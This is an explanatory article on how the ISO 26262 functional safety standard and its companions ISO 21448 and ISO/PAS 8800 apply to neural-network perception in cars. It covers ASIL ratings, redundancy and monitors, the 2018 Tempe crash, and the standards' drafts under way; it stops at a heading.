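# ISO 26262 and machine learning: functional safety standards for neural networks in cars

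## What does ISO 26262 require of a vehicle's electronics?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. The standard is voluntary, and carmakers and their suppliers use it when they develop electronics whose malfunction could injure someone, such as the controllers for brakes, steering and headlights.

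Functional safety has a narrow meaning here: the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems cause. The scope statement in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) leaves out electric shock, fire, smoke and similar dangers unless a malfunction directly causes them. It also leaves out nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. (A camera that works as designed and still misses a pedestrian in fog is a matter for a companion standard, ISO 21448.)

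Much of the standard concerns software, which it assumes people specify and then write. Many driver assistance systems now recognise pedestrians and other cars with neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data and so fit that assumption badly. How badly they fit depends on what the standard requires of ordinary electronics.

### Origins and editions

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a functional safety standard for all industries, to vehicles. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first parts of IEC 61508 in 1998. The first edition of ISO 26262, titled *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, appeared in 2011. It had ten parts and covered series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg.

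The second edition of ISO 26262, of December 2018, has twelve parts and covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. ISO/TC 22/SC 32, a subcommittee on electrical and electronic components, prepared it. The edition added requirements for trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, and guidance for semiconductors. ISO's list of main changes also includes cybersecurity references and fuller guidance on software safety analysis, but not machine learning.

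ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, but the 2018 edition remains current. ISO confirmed the 2018 text of Part 6, which covers software, in 2024 but now lists it as due for revision. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026. Part 2 is also at the draft stage, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL Solutions forecast publication in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence among the topics, but that forecast is almost three years old.

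### Random and systematic failures

Engineers who follow the standard guard against random hardware failures and systematic failures, and they treat the two very differently.

A random hardware failure occurs in a single part at an unpredictable time. For example, a solder joint may crack, or a stray particle may flip a bit in memory. Across millions of chips, these failures follow a probability distribution, so engineers can estimate their rate.

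A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, coding or manufacture. The failure recurs whenever the same conditions occur. Every copy of the product has the mistake, so fitting a second identical unit does not help. Software does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic.

The vocabulary also distinguishes a fault from an error and a failure. If a programmer types a wrong constant into a braking controller, the constant is the fault. The controller then computes an incorrect closing speed, which is the error. If the car brakes for no reason as a result, that is the failure.

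### From the item to the finished car

Work begins with the concept phase, which ISO (2018) divides into item definition, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and a functional safety concept. The item is the system, or combination of systems, that carries out some function of the whole vehicle. Take automatic emergency braking as an example. The development team would go through roughly these steps:

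1. **Item definition.** The team describes what the braking function does, where its boundaries lie and which other systems it depends on.
2. **HARA.** The team works out how the function could malfunction, in which driving situations that would be dangerous, and how serious each combination is. Unintended hard braking is one obvious hazard.
3. **Safety goal.** The team writes a top-level requirement against each hazard, here that the car must not brake hard without cause.
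4. **Functional safety concept.** The goal becomes a set of functional requirements, for example that the system must detect and cancel an unjustified braking request.
5. **Technical safety requirements.** The team decides which controller performs the check and how fast, and divides the work between hardware and software.
6. **Hardware and software development.** The two proceed in parallel, each with its own requirements, design and tests.
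7. **Integration, verification and validation.** Engineers assemble the parts, test them against their specifications, and finally check the safety goals in the vehicle itself.

Verification checks a piece of work against its specification, while validation checks that the safety goals were right and that the real car meets them. A braking system could pass every verification step and still fail validation because someone set the wrong safety goal.

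The lifecycle continues after release, through production and service to decommissioning. Each requirement also has to be traceable throughout. An assessor should be able to trace a line of code back to the hazard that justifies it.

### How a hazard gets its rating

The HARA gives each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), which determines how rigorous the development must be. Below A is QM, for quality management, where a company's ordinary quality processes are enough. ISO's vocabulary (2018) states that QM is not an ASIL.

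Engineers rate each hazard together with a driving situation, a combination called a hazardous event. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights going out in the dark on a winding country road. The same failure in a car park at noon would be a different event with a different rating.

Each event gets three ratings:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light to moderate injuries) through S2 (severe or life-threatening injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, or death).
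- **Exposure** runs from E1 (very low probability of being in the situation) through E2 (low) and E3 (medium) to E4 (high).
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (simple to control) through C2 (most drivers could prevent the injury) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

There is also a zero class on each scale, for events that need no ASIL at all. For the highest severity, S3, the ratings combine as follows:

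| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Each step down in severity also lowers the result by one level, until it reaches QM. Adding the three digits reproduces the whole scheme: a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

When a malfunction makes a car brake hard on a motorway, a following car could hit it at high speed and kill someone, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. The driver can do little about brakes that apply themselves, and the driver behind has very little time to react, so controllability is C3. The sum is 10, which makes the event ASIL D. If the malfunction were dangerous only in some unusual motorway situation and the team rated exposure at E2, the sum would fall to 8 and the event would be ASIL B, although the crash would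 be just as deadly.

Exposure here means how often the driving situation arises, not how often the brakes malfunction. A team doing a HARA assumes the malfunction happens and rates what would follow, so it can do the analysis before anyone has designed the hardware.

These ratings are judgements, and two competent teams can reach different ones. Severity has the most objective basis, since the standard refers to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of injuries. Controllability is harder to judge because it depends on what a typical driver would manage in a second or two. Exposure depends on how the team describes the situation. "Driving on a motorway" is common, while "driving on a wet motorway at night with a lorry close behind" is much rarer, so a team could make almost any event look unusual by defining situations narrowly enough. SAE International, an engineering association,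 has published separate guidance (J2980) to make the ratings more consistent, though they still require judgement.

### Splitting a requirement between independent elements

Every requirement derived from the safety goal has the same ASIL as the goal. For an ASIL D goal, this could mean developing a large, complicated system to the strictest rules throughout. To avoid this, the team can use ASIL decomposition, assigning the requirement redundantly to two sufficiently independent elements. Each element must satisfy the requirement alone, but the team may then develop one or both to a lower level.

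Part 9 of the first edition (ISO, 2011) allowed three ways to split an ASIL D requirement: into C and A, into B and B, or into D and QM. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so the second option is B(D) plus B(D). In the motorway example, two different controllers could each block an unjustified braking request. If they are independent, the team may develop each to ASIL B.

The D and QM option is the most uneven. It suits a design in which a simple safety mechanism supervises a complex main function. The mechanism must meet the full ASIL D, while ordinary quality management can be enough for the main function. ISO notes that safety mechanisms are generally smaller and less complex than the functions they protect, which makes the strict development more manageable. The option is therefore attractive when the main function is a neural network.

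Using redundancy to lower an ASIL requires independent elements, and duplication alone rarely makes them independent. Two copies of the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so ISO generally considers identical duplicates insufficient. Shared causes can also defeat a comparison between two elements. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of a system that reports a fault if two temperature sensors differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift the same way, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault.

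Decomposition has other limits. It does not relax the targets for random hardware failures, and reviews, audits and assessments of functional safety stay at the level of the original goal. The component that chooses between two redundant channels generally cannot have a lower level, since its failure could undo the benefit of having both. If switching an element off does not make the car safe, as with steering at speed, the team must also show that the redundant elements will be available when needed.

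### Numbers for hardware

Random failures have rates, so the standard can set numerical targets for them. In Part 5, ISO (2018) calls for two evaluations. The first assesses the hardware architecture and how much of the failure rate its safety mechanisms cover, including hidden faults that cause harm only once a second fault occurs. The second estimates how often random hardware failures would violate a safety goal.

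For the second evaluation, these are the targets that engineers commonly quote:

| ASIL | Target rate of violations from random hardware failures |
|---|---|
| A | no target |
| B | below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| C | below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| D | below 10⁻⁸ per hour |

The ASIL D figure means less than one violation in 100 million operating hours. No single car will run that long, but a million cars that each drive for an hour a day reach that total in 100 days. A large fleet can therefore meet the target and still have an occasional violation.

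### Methods for software

ISO 26262 sets no target failure rate for software. Software failures are systematic, so there is no wear-out rate to estimate, and the standard relies on the development process instead. Higher ASILs call for more demanding methods. An ASIL D label on a piece of software therefore describes the process used to build and check it, rather than how often it will fail.

The process follows the V-model, in which each level of specification has a matching level of testing. The left side of the V runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs back up from single units to the complete software. In the 2018 edition of Part 6, the stages pair up like this:

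| Specification and design (downwards) | Matching check (upwards) |
|---|---|
| Software safety requirements | Testing of the embedded software |
| Software architectural design | Software integration and verification |
| Software unit design and implementation | Software unit verification |

A unit is the smallest piece of software that engineers test separately, such as a single function. The architecture describes how the units fit together. The scheme works only if each level's specification is precise enough to check the next level against.

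For many stages, Part 6 provides a table of methods or topics with a mark for each ASIL. A double plus (++) means highly recommended, a single plus (+) means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. If the entries are numbered 1, 2, 3, all the recommended methods apply, although a team may substitute others with a justification. If they are numbered 1a, 1b, 1c, they are alternatives, and the team picks a suitable combination. It should prefer the more strongly recommended methods and must explain why its choice satisfies the requirement.

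Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce a short table from the 2011 edition. It covers ways of handling errors in the software architecture:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| 1b Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| 1d Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

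A static recovery mechanism returns the software to a workable state by a method the designers chose beforehand, such as repeating a failed calculation. Graceful degradation keeps the most important functions running and drops others. Independent parallel redundancy uses separate channels to do the same job. Correcting codes add bits that let the software repair corrupted data.

The advice on recovery mechanisms and correcting codes is the same at every ASIL. Graceful degradation becomes highly recommended at ASIL C. The advice on redundancy changes the most, from no recommendation at ASIL A and B to highly recommended at ASIL D, which makes sense given its cost.

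Salay and colleagues read the last column as requiring redundancy for an ASIL D item, which is slightly stronger than the rules for reading the tables support. The four entries are alternatives, so a team could in principle choose a different combination. But it would have to justify leaving out a highly recommended method, and an assessor might well reject the justification.

Other tables cover how to write code. One lists the topics that a company's coding guidelines should address and marks low complexity, strong typing (strict rules about which kinds of data can mix) and naming conventions as ++ for every ASIL. It also includes defensive techniques, such as checking that a divisor is not zero before dividing. The 2011 edition made no recommendation on these techniques for ASIL A, but the 2018 edition recommends them. ISO cites MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for the C programming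 language, as an example of a suitable guideline.

A company that claims compliance with ISO 26262 must meet every requirement unless it can show that the requirement does not apply to its project or give a reason why non-compliance is acceptable. Someone must evaluate that reason under the standard's rules for safety management.

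## Why do neural networks fit its software rules badly?

A neural network that recognises pedestrians breaks the V-model's chain of specifications and checks near the bottom of the V, where ordinary software would have a detailed design and code that follows it. Developers instead give the network a large set of labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The result is an ML component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

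### A training set is not a specification

ISO 26262 assumes that people have fully specified what a component should do. Without that specification, an assessor cannot trace the finished software back to a safety requirement and from there to a hazard. A training set is always an incomplete specification. A million labelled photographs specify the correct output only for those photographs, whereas a written rule such as "brake if the gap is closing faster than a set speed" also covers cases nobody has thought of. Spanfelner and colleagues raised this objection in 2012, in a paper on applying ISO 26262 to driver assistance systems, and Salay and colleagues took it up in 2017.

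Training cannot serve as verification either. The algorithm is designed to make the network fit the training set, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network will handle other inputs.

Spanfelner and colleagues doubted that anyone could write the missing specification for perception. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but so is someone in a wheelchair, or someone whose head is hidden behind a sign. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, add that a rule based on body parts raises the same problem again, since the software would then need definitions of a leg and a head. Research on human categories suggests that rules capture them only partly and that examples are needed for the rest. If so, perception may require machine learning, which learns from examples, for the same reason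 that it is hard to specify.

A team can trace a clear requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard. It can also specify which images to collect and check the collection against that specification. But it can't trace these requirements to the network's weights.

### Opacity and retraining

Even with a perfect specification, an assessor would struggle to check a neural network by reading it. A reviewer can follow the named variables and conditions in code, but a network has a very large number of weights, and few of them correspond to anything a person would recognise.

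Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much each problem limits the use of Part 6's verification methods, which examine the design and code, and its testing methods, which run the software. For each problem, they calculated the share of methods that would still be usable, counting highly recommended methods double and averaging over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
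|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Opacity hardly affects testing but rules out about three quarters of verification. A pedestrian detector usually has both problems, and the paper gives no figure for the two combined.

Retraining a network also makes its earlier safety assessment hard to reuse. In ordinary software, a repair to one function leaves the others as they were, and most of the earlier safety analysis still holds. But if a team finds that its detector misses people at dusk and retrains it with added dusk images, any of the weights can change. According to Salay and colleagues, even training on the same data can produce a structurally different network that behaves much like the old one.

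### Which of the standard's methods still apply?

Salay and colleagues searched the ten parts of the 2011 edition for places where a machine learning component would need different treatment from other software, and found five areas. One is hazard identification, because drivers who overestimate an assistance system may stop watching the road, which can cause harm without any malfunction. Another is faults, which take new forms such as errors in the training data or a badly chosen network structure, although the resulting failure is still a wrong output. The other three are the training set, how much of the system machine learning replaces, and the number of required techniques that assume code.

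For the techniques, they counted 75 in Part 6, of which 34 apply to single software units. (Salay and Czarnecki later counted 83 in all.) Assuming that networks would appear only inside units, with conventional code connecting them, they sorted the 34 into three categories:

| Category | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies unchanged | Analysis of boundary values | It tests inputs at the edges of their permitted ranges, without looking inside the software |
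| Needs adapting | Walk-through | Reviewers step through the code together, which they cannot do with weights |
| Does not apply | No multiple use of variable names | A trained network has no variable names |

About 40% of the unit-level techniques (roughly 14 of 34) did not apply to neural networks at all. Some techniques that involve looking inside the software did apply. In fault injection, for example, engineers deliberately damage a component to see what happens, and they can do this to a network by breaking connections or changing weights at random.

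The 40% figure is easy to read too much into because it gives a rule about variable names the same weight as a rule about formal proof. Losing the naming rule does no harm, since a network cannot contain naming mistakes. A more serious problem is that most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply belong to the lower ASILs, so the fit is worst at the higher levels, where the standard requires the most rigour.

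### Could a wrong answer count as a hardware failure?

Engineers in the Swedish vehicle industry ran into these problems in practice. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with industry partners in a project that included Volvo's truck and car makers. Participants discussed a camera that uses a neural network to detect animals on the road. The car may hit an animal that the network misses, or brake for one that isn't there and be struck from behind.

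The participants identified several basic questions that were still open, such as whether a network is a software unit or a larger component and what complete test coverage of a network would mean. They also asked whether a misclassification might count as a hardware failure and be subject to the standard's numerical targets for hardware.

That last idea has some appeal, because the hardware rules accept that parts will sometimes fail and limit how often. But a hypothetical camera network that processes 10 frames a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong would make 3.6 errors an hour on average, out of 36,000 frames. The usual hardware target for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ violations per hour, which is 360 million times lower.

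The comparison overstates the network's risk, because one wrong frame is rarely dangerous. The camera delivers another frame a tenth of a second later, and the system might brake only after getting the same result from several frames. If errors were independent, three wrong frames in a row would occur about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is close to the ASIL D figure.

But errors in successive frames are not independent. The frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused an error in one will probably cause an error in the next. The same average of 3.6 errors an hour could come from a single burst of 36 wrong frames every ten hours. Such a burst lasts 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres. A per-frame error rate does not distinguish brief, harmless errors from a long failure to detect a person.

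ISO 26262 also sets no software target to compare the figure with. Salay and Czarnecki explain that a low hardware failure rate is acceptable because nobody can eliminate random failures, whereas programmers can correct every software error they know about. As they read the unit-testing rules, each failed test is serious at every ASIL. A network that is right on 99.99% of 100,000 test images still has ten known failures, and retraining to remove them may introduce others.

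Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, 20 of them in the automotive industry. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations saw verification and validation of machine learning as particularly challenging, and ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. The team recruited respondents through its own network and LinkedIn, and none claimed to be a machine learning expert, so the results are only a rough guide to opinion at the time.

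### Adapting the rules

One response is to treat the network as a single software unit, keep everything around it conventional, and tailor the rules for that unit. Salay and Czarnecki went through each requirement in Part 6 of the 2011 edition to see what this would involve.

Their version first requires the team to ask whether ordinary code could do the job acceptably. If it could, the team must write that code instead of using machine learning. A requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres needs a neural network, but a requirement to detect obstacles within 10 metres may not, since radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can find solid objects with conventional signal processing. The broader requirement is sometimes enough, because a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians.

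If a network is necessary, two documents together replace the complete specification. The first is a partial specification, which contains whatever the team can state firmly, for example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. It can also list changes to an image that should not affect the answer. A detector *F* is invariant under a change *g* if *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. If *g* adds snow to a street scene, for instance, the detector should still find the same pedestrian. Like an ordinary specification, a partial specification covers an unlimited number of cases, and engineers can use it to create extra training images as well as tests.

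The second document requires the images in the dataset to cover the range of conditions the car will meet, with more examples where an error would be riskier. Dangerous situations are often rare, so a dataset that matches everyday driving may contain very few of them.

Salay and Czarnecki would also require the team to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and to check why each test passed or failed. A detector might pass because the pedestrian images in the dataset happened to be brighter than the others, a difference it could not rely on when driving on a real road.

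These proposals give an assessor much more to examine, but they do not restore the V-model. A network could satisfy the height rule and pass every snow test and still miss the person in the wheelchair. Checking why a network passed a test requires interpretability, which neural networks lack, and the two researchers acknowledge that many of their requirements depend on unfinished research. Calling a large perception network one "unit" is also a loose use of the term, since the standard limits component size so that people can understand each component.

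Salay and colleagues had suggested the more general remedy of judging techniques by their intent. For example, the ban on reusing variable names is meant to prevent confusion that could hide bugs. The standard could instead require accepted techniques for making an implementation clearer and let the developer choose among them. This works well for rules that exist only because of languages such as C, and it would also help developers who use other styles of programming.

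Rules intended to help people understand the software are harder to adapt to neural networks when there is no accepted substitute. For example, engineers test ordinary code by measuring whether the tests have exercised every branch, and researchers have proposed measuring how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. But a reviewer can read the condition on an untested branch and find the specific gap in the tests, while an inactive neuron usually gives much less information about what they missed.

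Borg and colleagues did not believe quick fixes to ISO 26262 would be enough, and thought new standards would probably be needed for neural networks.

### Monitors and redundant channels

Instead of making the network itself trustworthy, a team can put other safeguards around it. Spanfelner and colleagues favoured this approach, according to Borg and colleagues. Any model of a car's surroundings simplifies them and will sometimes be inadequate, so designers should accept this and add measures that meet the safety goal anyway. Salay and Czarnecki describe several such designs:

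| Design | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several different networks or other models vote | Models that make different mistakes |
| Safety envelope | Conventional code enforces a safety limit, and the network chooses among the options inside it | A safety requirement that people can fully specify |
| Simplex architecture | A cautious conventional rule takes over when the network's confidence is low | A reliable measure of confidence |
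| Run-time check | A monitor compares outputs with the partial specification and switches to a safe state after a violation | A partial specification that catches the dangerous errors |

How well a monitor works depends on the error it has to catch. If the network reports a pedestrian on an empty motorway and the car prepares to brake hard, a simple radar check can find that nothing is there and cancel the braking request. A conventional monitor therefore works well for the safety goal "do not brake hard without cause".

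A missed pedestrian is much harder to catch because "no pedestrian" is a plausible output and breaks no rule about height. A monitor could detect the error only by finding the pedestrian itself, which is the task that required a network in the first place. This also limits ASIL decomposition into a strict monitor and a QM network, since a simple monitor could not satisfy the requirement alone.

A safety envelope avoids the problem by reacting to any solid object, whether or not it is a person. But a car that brakes for every object will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and unintended hard braking can itself be an ASIL D hazard. The category also matters for predicting movement, because a pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road and a litter bin will not.

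Many classifiers draw a boundary between categories, and developers often treat an input's distance from that boundary as a measure of confidence. Borg and colleagues cite work by Varshney and colleagues that found this measure unreliable in regions with few training examples, which are the unusual cases where the fallback is most needed.

Participants in the Swedish workshops paid particular attention to a "safety cage", which checks whether the input resembles the training data and, if it does not, hands control to a system with no machine learning. It would probably not catch the network's mistakes on ordinary street scenes, because these resemble the training data. The conventional system must also keep the car safe after the handover. An emergency braking assistant could perhaps switch itself off and warn the driver, but a driverless car in traffic cannot do this.

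Adding a second network helps if the two networks' outputs differ when one is wrong. Teams can make this more likely by using different model types and training data. However, two networks trained on similar images may still miss the same person, and their matching outputs would then be falsely reassuring. Networks that differ only slightly raise much the same concern as identical copies of a program.

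### End-to-end driving networks

In all of these designs, the network is one part of a larger system. An end-to-end network instead converts sensor data directly into driving commands. Salay and colleagues discuss an early example from 2016, in which Bojarski and colleagues trained a network to steer from raw sensor data, with no separate components for finding the lane or planning a path.

They advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end networks and should allow machine learning only at the component level. The standard expects a stable hierarchy of parts that engineers can specify and check separately. Researchers may be able to identify parts with distinct functions inside an end-to-end network, but those parts emerge during training and can change arbitrarily when the training data changes. In some cases, an end-to-end network also needs exponentially more training data than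 a system with a programmed architecture. Salay and Czarnecki left end-to-end networks out of their 2018 proposals.

Companies have put end-to-end systems on the road despite the advice. Their use does not settle the original objection, which was about what an assessor can check rather than how well the car drives. However smoothly it drives, a system that produces only steering and braking commands has no separate pedestrian detector for a team to test. Conventional code can still compare the commands with radar or lidar readings and block some dangerous ones, but this is the safety envelope again, and it still has difficulty telling people from other objects.

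### What might the third edition change?

The third edition of ISO 26262 could address some of this directly, but it is not finished. According to ISO, twelve-week ballots on the drafts of Part 5 (hardware) and Part 10 (guidelines) began on 14 October 2026, so they should close in early January 2027. Part 6 matters most for neural networks. DIN lists it as a working draft (ISO/WD 26262-6) and gives 21 October 2024 as the start of work on it.

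The expected date is late 2027. In January 2024, Ward, head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as likely but subject to change (*Developments in ISO 26262*, 2024). The October ballots are compatible with this forecast.

The content of the new edition is much less certain. UL Solutions expected it to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and to extend Annex C, which covers software configuration in the 2018 edition. But UL Solutions made this forecast in January 2024, months before work on Part 6 formally began, so it is weak evidence of what the final text will contain.

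The scope statements for the drafts of Parts 5 and 10 still exclude nominal performance. ISO may have carried over the old wording, since the Part 5 statement also refers to 2018 editions of other parts. If the exclusion remains, a network that works as trained but misses a pedestrian will still fall largely under other standards.

One open question Ward listed is how to keep ISO 26262 aligned with ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on AI safety in road vehicles. In March 2026 ISO received a proposal for another document, ISO 8800-2, which would set general AI safety requirements and leave the details for machine learning to later parts. The most specific rules for neural networks may therefore end up outside ISO 26262.

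## What do ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add?

A pedestrian detector can miss someone even when nothing in it has broken. ISO 26262 largely leaves this hazard out because it is based on the assumption that a system is safe when it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers such hazards for driving functions in general, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for components that use AI.

### The Tempe crash

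On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found that the driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

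Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
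| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing. When a classification lasted long enough, the software assumed she would travel along her lane, as a car or cyclist normally would.

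The car did not brake when the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow down gradually in that situation. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking system.

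The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the driving system's functional limitations.

Recognition was part of the problem, but so were the design decisions to discard the position history and delay the brakes. The software apparently carried out both decisions as intended. An engineer could call them systematic faults, but checking the code against its design would not have revealed them.

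### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 began as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO publishes faster and with less consensus than a full standard. The first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), came out ten months after the Tempe crash. The full standard, published in June 2022, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on what happens after release.

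ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. It distinguishes two types of insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as leaving out an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range or a classifier's poor accuracy.

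An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The classifier's inaccuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a car is the triggering condition. The wrong output makes the whole vehicle behave hazardously, and someone may be hurt if, for instance, another car is following closely.

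In these terms, the unstable classification at Tempe was a performance insufficiency, and the rule that discarded the woman's position history was probably an insufficiency of specification. A person wheeling a bicycle across the road at night triggered both. The operator's inattention resembles what ISO calls indirect misuse, which does not cause the hazardous behaviour but makes it harder to control. ISO 21448 covers misuse if a manufacturer could reasonably foresee it.

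ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they need different remedies. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms that interpret the car's surroundings. It is not meant for functions that already have trusted verification methods, such as airbags.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

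| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make the risk from areas 2 and 3 acceptably low. The team first describes the function, identifies hazards and sets an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given distance. It then looks for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.

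For a known hazardous scenario, the team can improve the system, restrict when it operates, hand control to the driver or make misuse less likely. If a retest shows the car now behaves safely, the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1. After the crash, Uber did something similar by simulating the same scene with software from September 2018. According to Uber, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence about that one scene, but the developers already knew what to fix.

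Area 3 is harder because nobody can list the scenarios in it. Teams look for unknown scenarios through long test drives and by varying details such as speed, distance and lighting in simulations. When they find a hazardous scenario, it moves into area 2, where they can work on it. They also need a statistical argument that the remaining risk, from scenarios they never find, is low enough.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario may be more dangerous than a thousand rare ones. Teams must also consider whether a triggering condition tends to occur in the very situations where it can do harm:

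P(situation and trigger) = P(situation) × P(trigger given the situation)

Suppose pedestrians cross ahead of the car during 2% of driving time and low sun blinds the camera during 5%. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.1% of the time. But if many people walk to work at sunrise, low sun might blind the camera during 20% of crossings, and the true figure would be 0.4%, four times as high.

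Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that figures like these require data from customers' cars, including records of drivers unexpectedly taking over, because no other source is sufficiently representative. ISO 21448 requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release, partly because traffic rules and other assumptions can change.

### Where ISO 21448 falls short for machine learning

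ISO 21448 explicitly covers insufficiencies of AI algorithms but gives little specific advice on them. In ISO's 2021 draft, machine learning took up about six pages of an informative annex, which contains guidance rather than requirements.

The standard is also vague about measurement. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds ambiguities in the standard's definitions. For example, "hazardous event" can be read in two ways, so two teams could calculate different risks for the same car.

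Neural networks also make the four areas less stable. An engineer can identify fog as a triggering condition, but a network may fail because of a pattern in the image that no person would notice. Retraining to fix one hazardous scenario may make a safe one hazardous, so the team would also have to retest area 1.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning, though ISO says it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It covers both AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism.

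ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and the cause of a problem determines which one applies. If a detector misses a person because a stray particle has flipped a bit in one of its weights, that is a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 tailors the rules of ISO 26262. If the detector misses a person in a wheelchair because its training images contained no wheelchairs, that is a functional insufficiency, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448.

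Some AI components need only one of the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that estimates how much charge a battery has left. The system has no complex sensors, so the case study uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

Two annexes, both informative rather than normative, address problems that researchers had raised with ISO 26262. Annex C analyses the gaps in that standard for machine learning. In ISO's August 2024 draft, most of this annex concerned Part 6, on software. Annex F covers how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks, a question that Borg and colleagues' workshops had left open.

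The document also proposes a causal model of AI errors for tracing a wrong output back to its root cause. UL Solutions gives the example of a training set that lacks a certain kind of animal because the specification was incomplete. When that animal appears on the road, the network fails to detect it or misclassifies it, and the car may hit it. The incomplete specification is the root cause, and the animal's presence is the triggering condition.

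*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) had already set out a similar chain and used it to judge safety measures. More training images might remove the cause of an error, while a later processing step might catch the wrong output. A team that knows which link a measure is supposed to break can test whether it does.

### Following one pedestrian detector

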